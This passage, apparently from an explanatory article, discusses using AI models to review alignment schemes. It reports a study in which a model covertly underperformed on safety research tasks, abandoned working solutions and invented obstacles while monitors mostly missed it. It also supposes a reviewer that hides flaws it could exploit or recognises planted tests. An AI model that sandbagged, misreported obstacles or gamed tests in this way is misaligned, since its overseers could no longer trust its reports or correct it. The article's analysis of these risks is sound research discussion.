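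Software that checks formal proofs can take over part of this work. But Green points out that somebody still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means, and that this often takes an expert. Anthropic expects cryptographers to face a problem software companies already have, which is that AI models find bugs faster than people can confirm and fix them.

### AI reviewers of alignment schemes

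Some claims about alignment can be checked as easily as a practical attack on a cipher. If a designer claims that a defence stops a chatbot from obeying instructions hidden in web pages, an AI reviewer can try thousands of such pages and report any that work. It can also look for errors in the theorems about debate, and people or proof-checking software can confirm what it finds. In these cases, AI reviewers could find flaws sooner, as they did with HAWK.

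AI reviewers could also speed up experiments. Auditors exposed the weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training by trying unfamiliar situations, and an AI reviewer can invent such situations faster than people can. But the reviewer can only test models that exist. If it argues that a training method will produce bad values in a much more capable model, nobody can check the argument by experiment. Alignment researchers already struggle to settle such disputes, and AI models could produce plausible arguments on both sides faster than anyone could evaluate them.

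A model has no obvious stake in a review of AES, but it might have one in a review of a method for controlling AI models. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when the work was framed as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

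The study is limited evidence about AI reviewers. Its figures come from coding tasks, not from a search for flaws in an alignment scheme, and the model completed few of the items under either description. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI concedes that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. A model with such doubts might work normally when asked to find flaws in a safety method. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour, but didn't find the exact cause.

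A reviewer that merely worked less hard would do limited damage. In the illustration above, if the model's success rate fell from 50% to about 31%, the same proportional drop as GPT-6 Astra's, an unsuccessful search would leave a 20% chance of a flaw instead of 16%. Selective failure would be far worse. If a model overlooked exactly the flaws that it or its successors could exploit, an unsuccessful search would be no evidence that those flaws were absent, however well the model did on other tasks.

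The refusal over AES caused less trouble because Claude was open about it. Claude wrote that it expected to find nothing, the researcher disagreed, and the search continued. Researchers can't correct a reviewer this way if it hides its lack of effort.

NIST could not assess the NSA's advice on Dual EC for itself. Developers who rely on an AI model to review their alignment schemes need to be able to assess the model's advice, particularly if they trained the model with the method under review.

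Developers could test an AI reviewer on flaws they already know about, as Fluri and colleagues did with 49 broken designs. They could plant flaws in training data or in a small model and count how many the reviewer reports. They could also give the reviewer the same task under different descriptions and compare the results, as OpenAI did. But a model that recognised the planted flaws as a test might report all of them and still withhold a real one.
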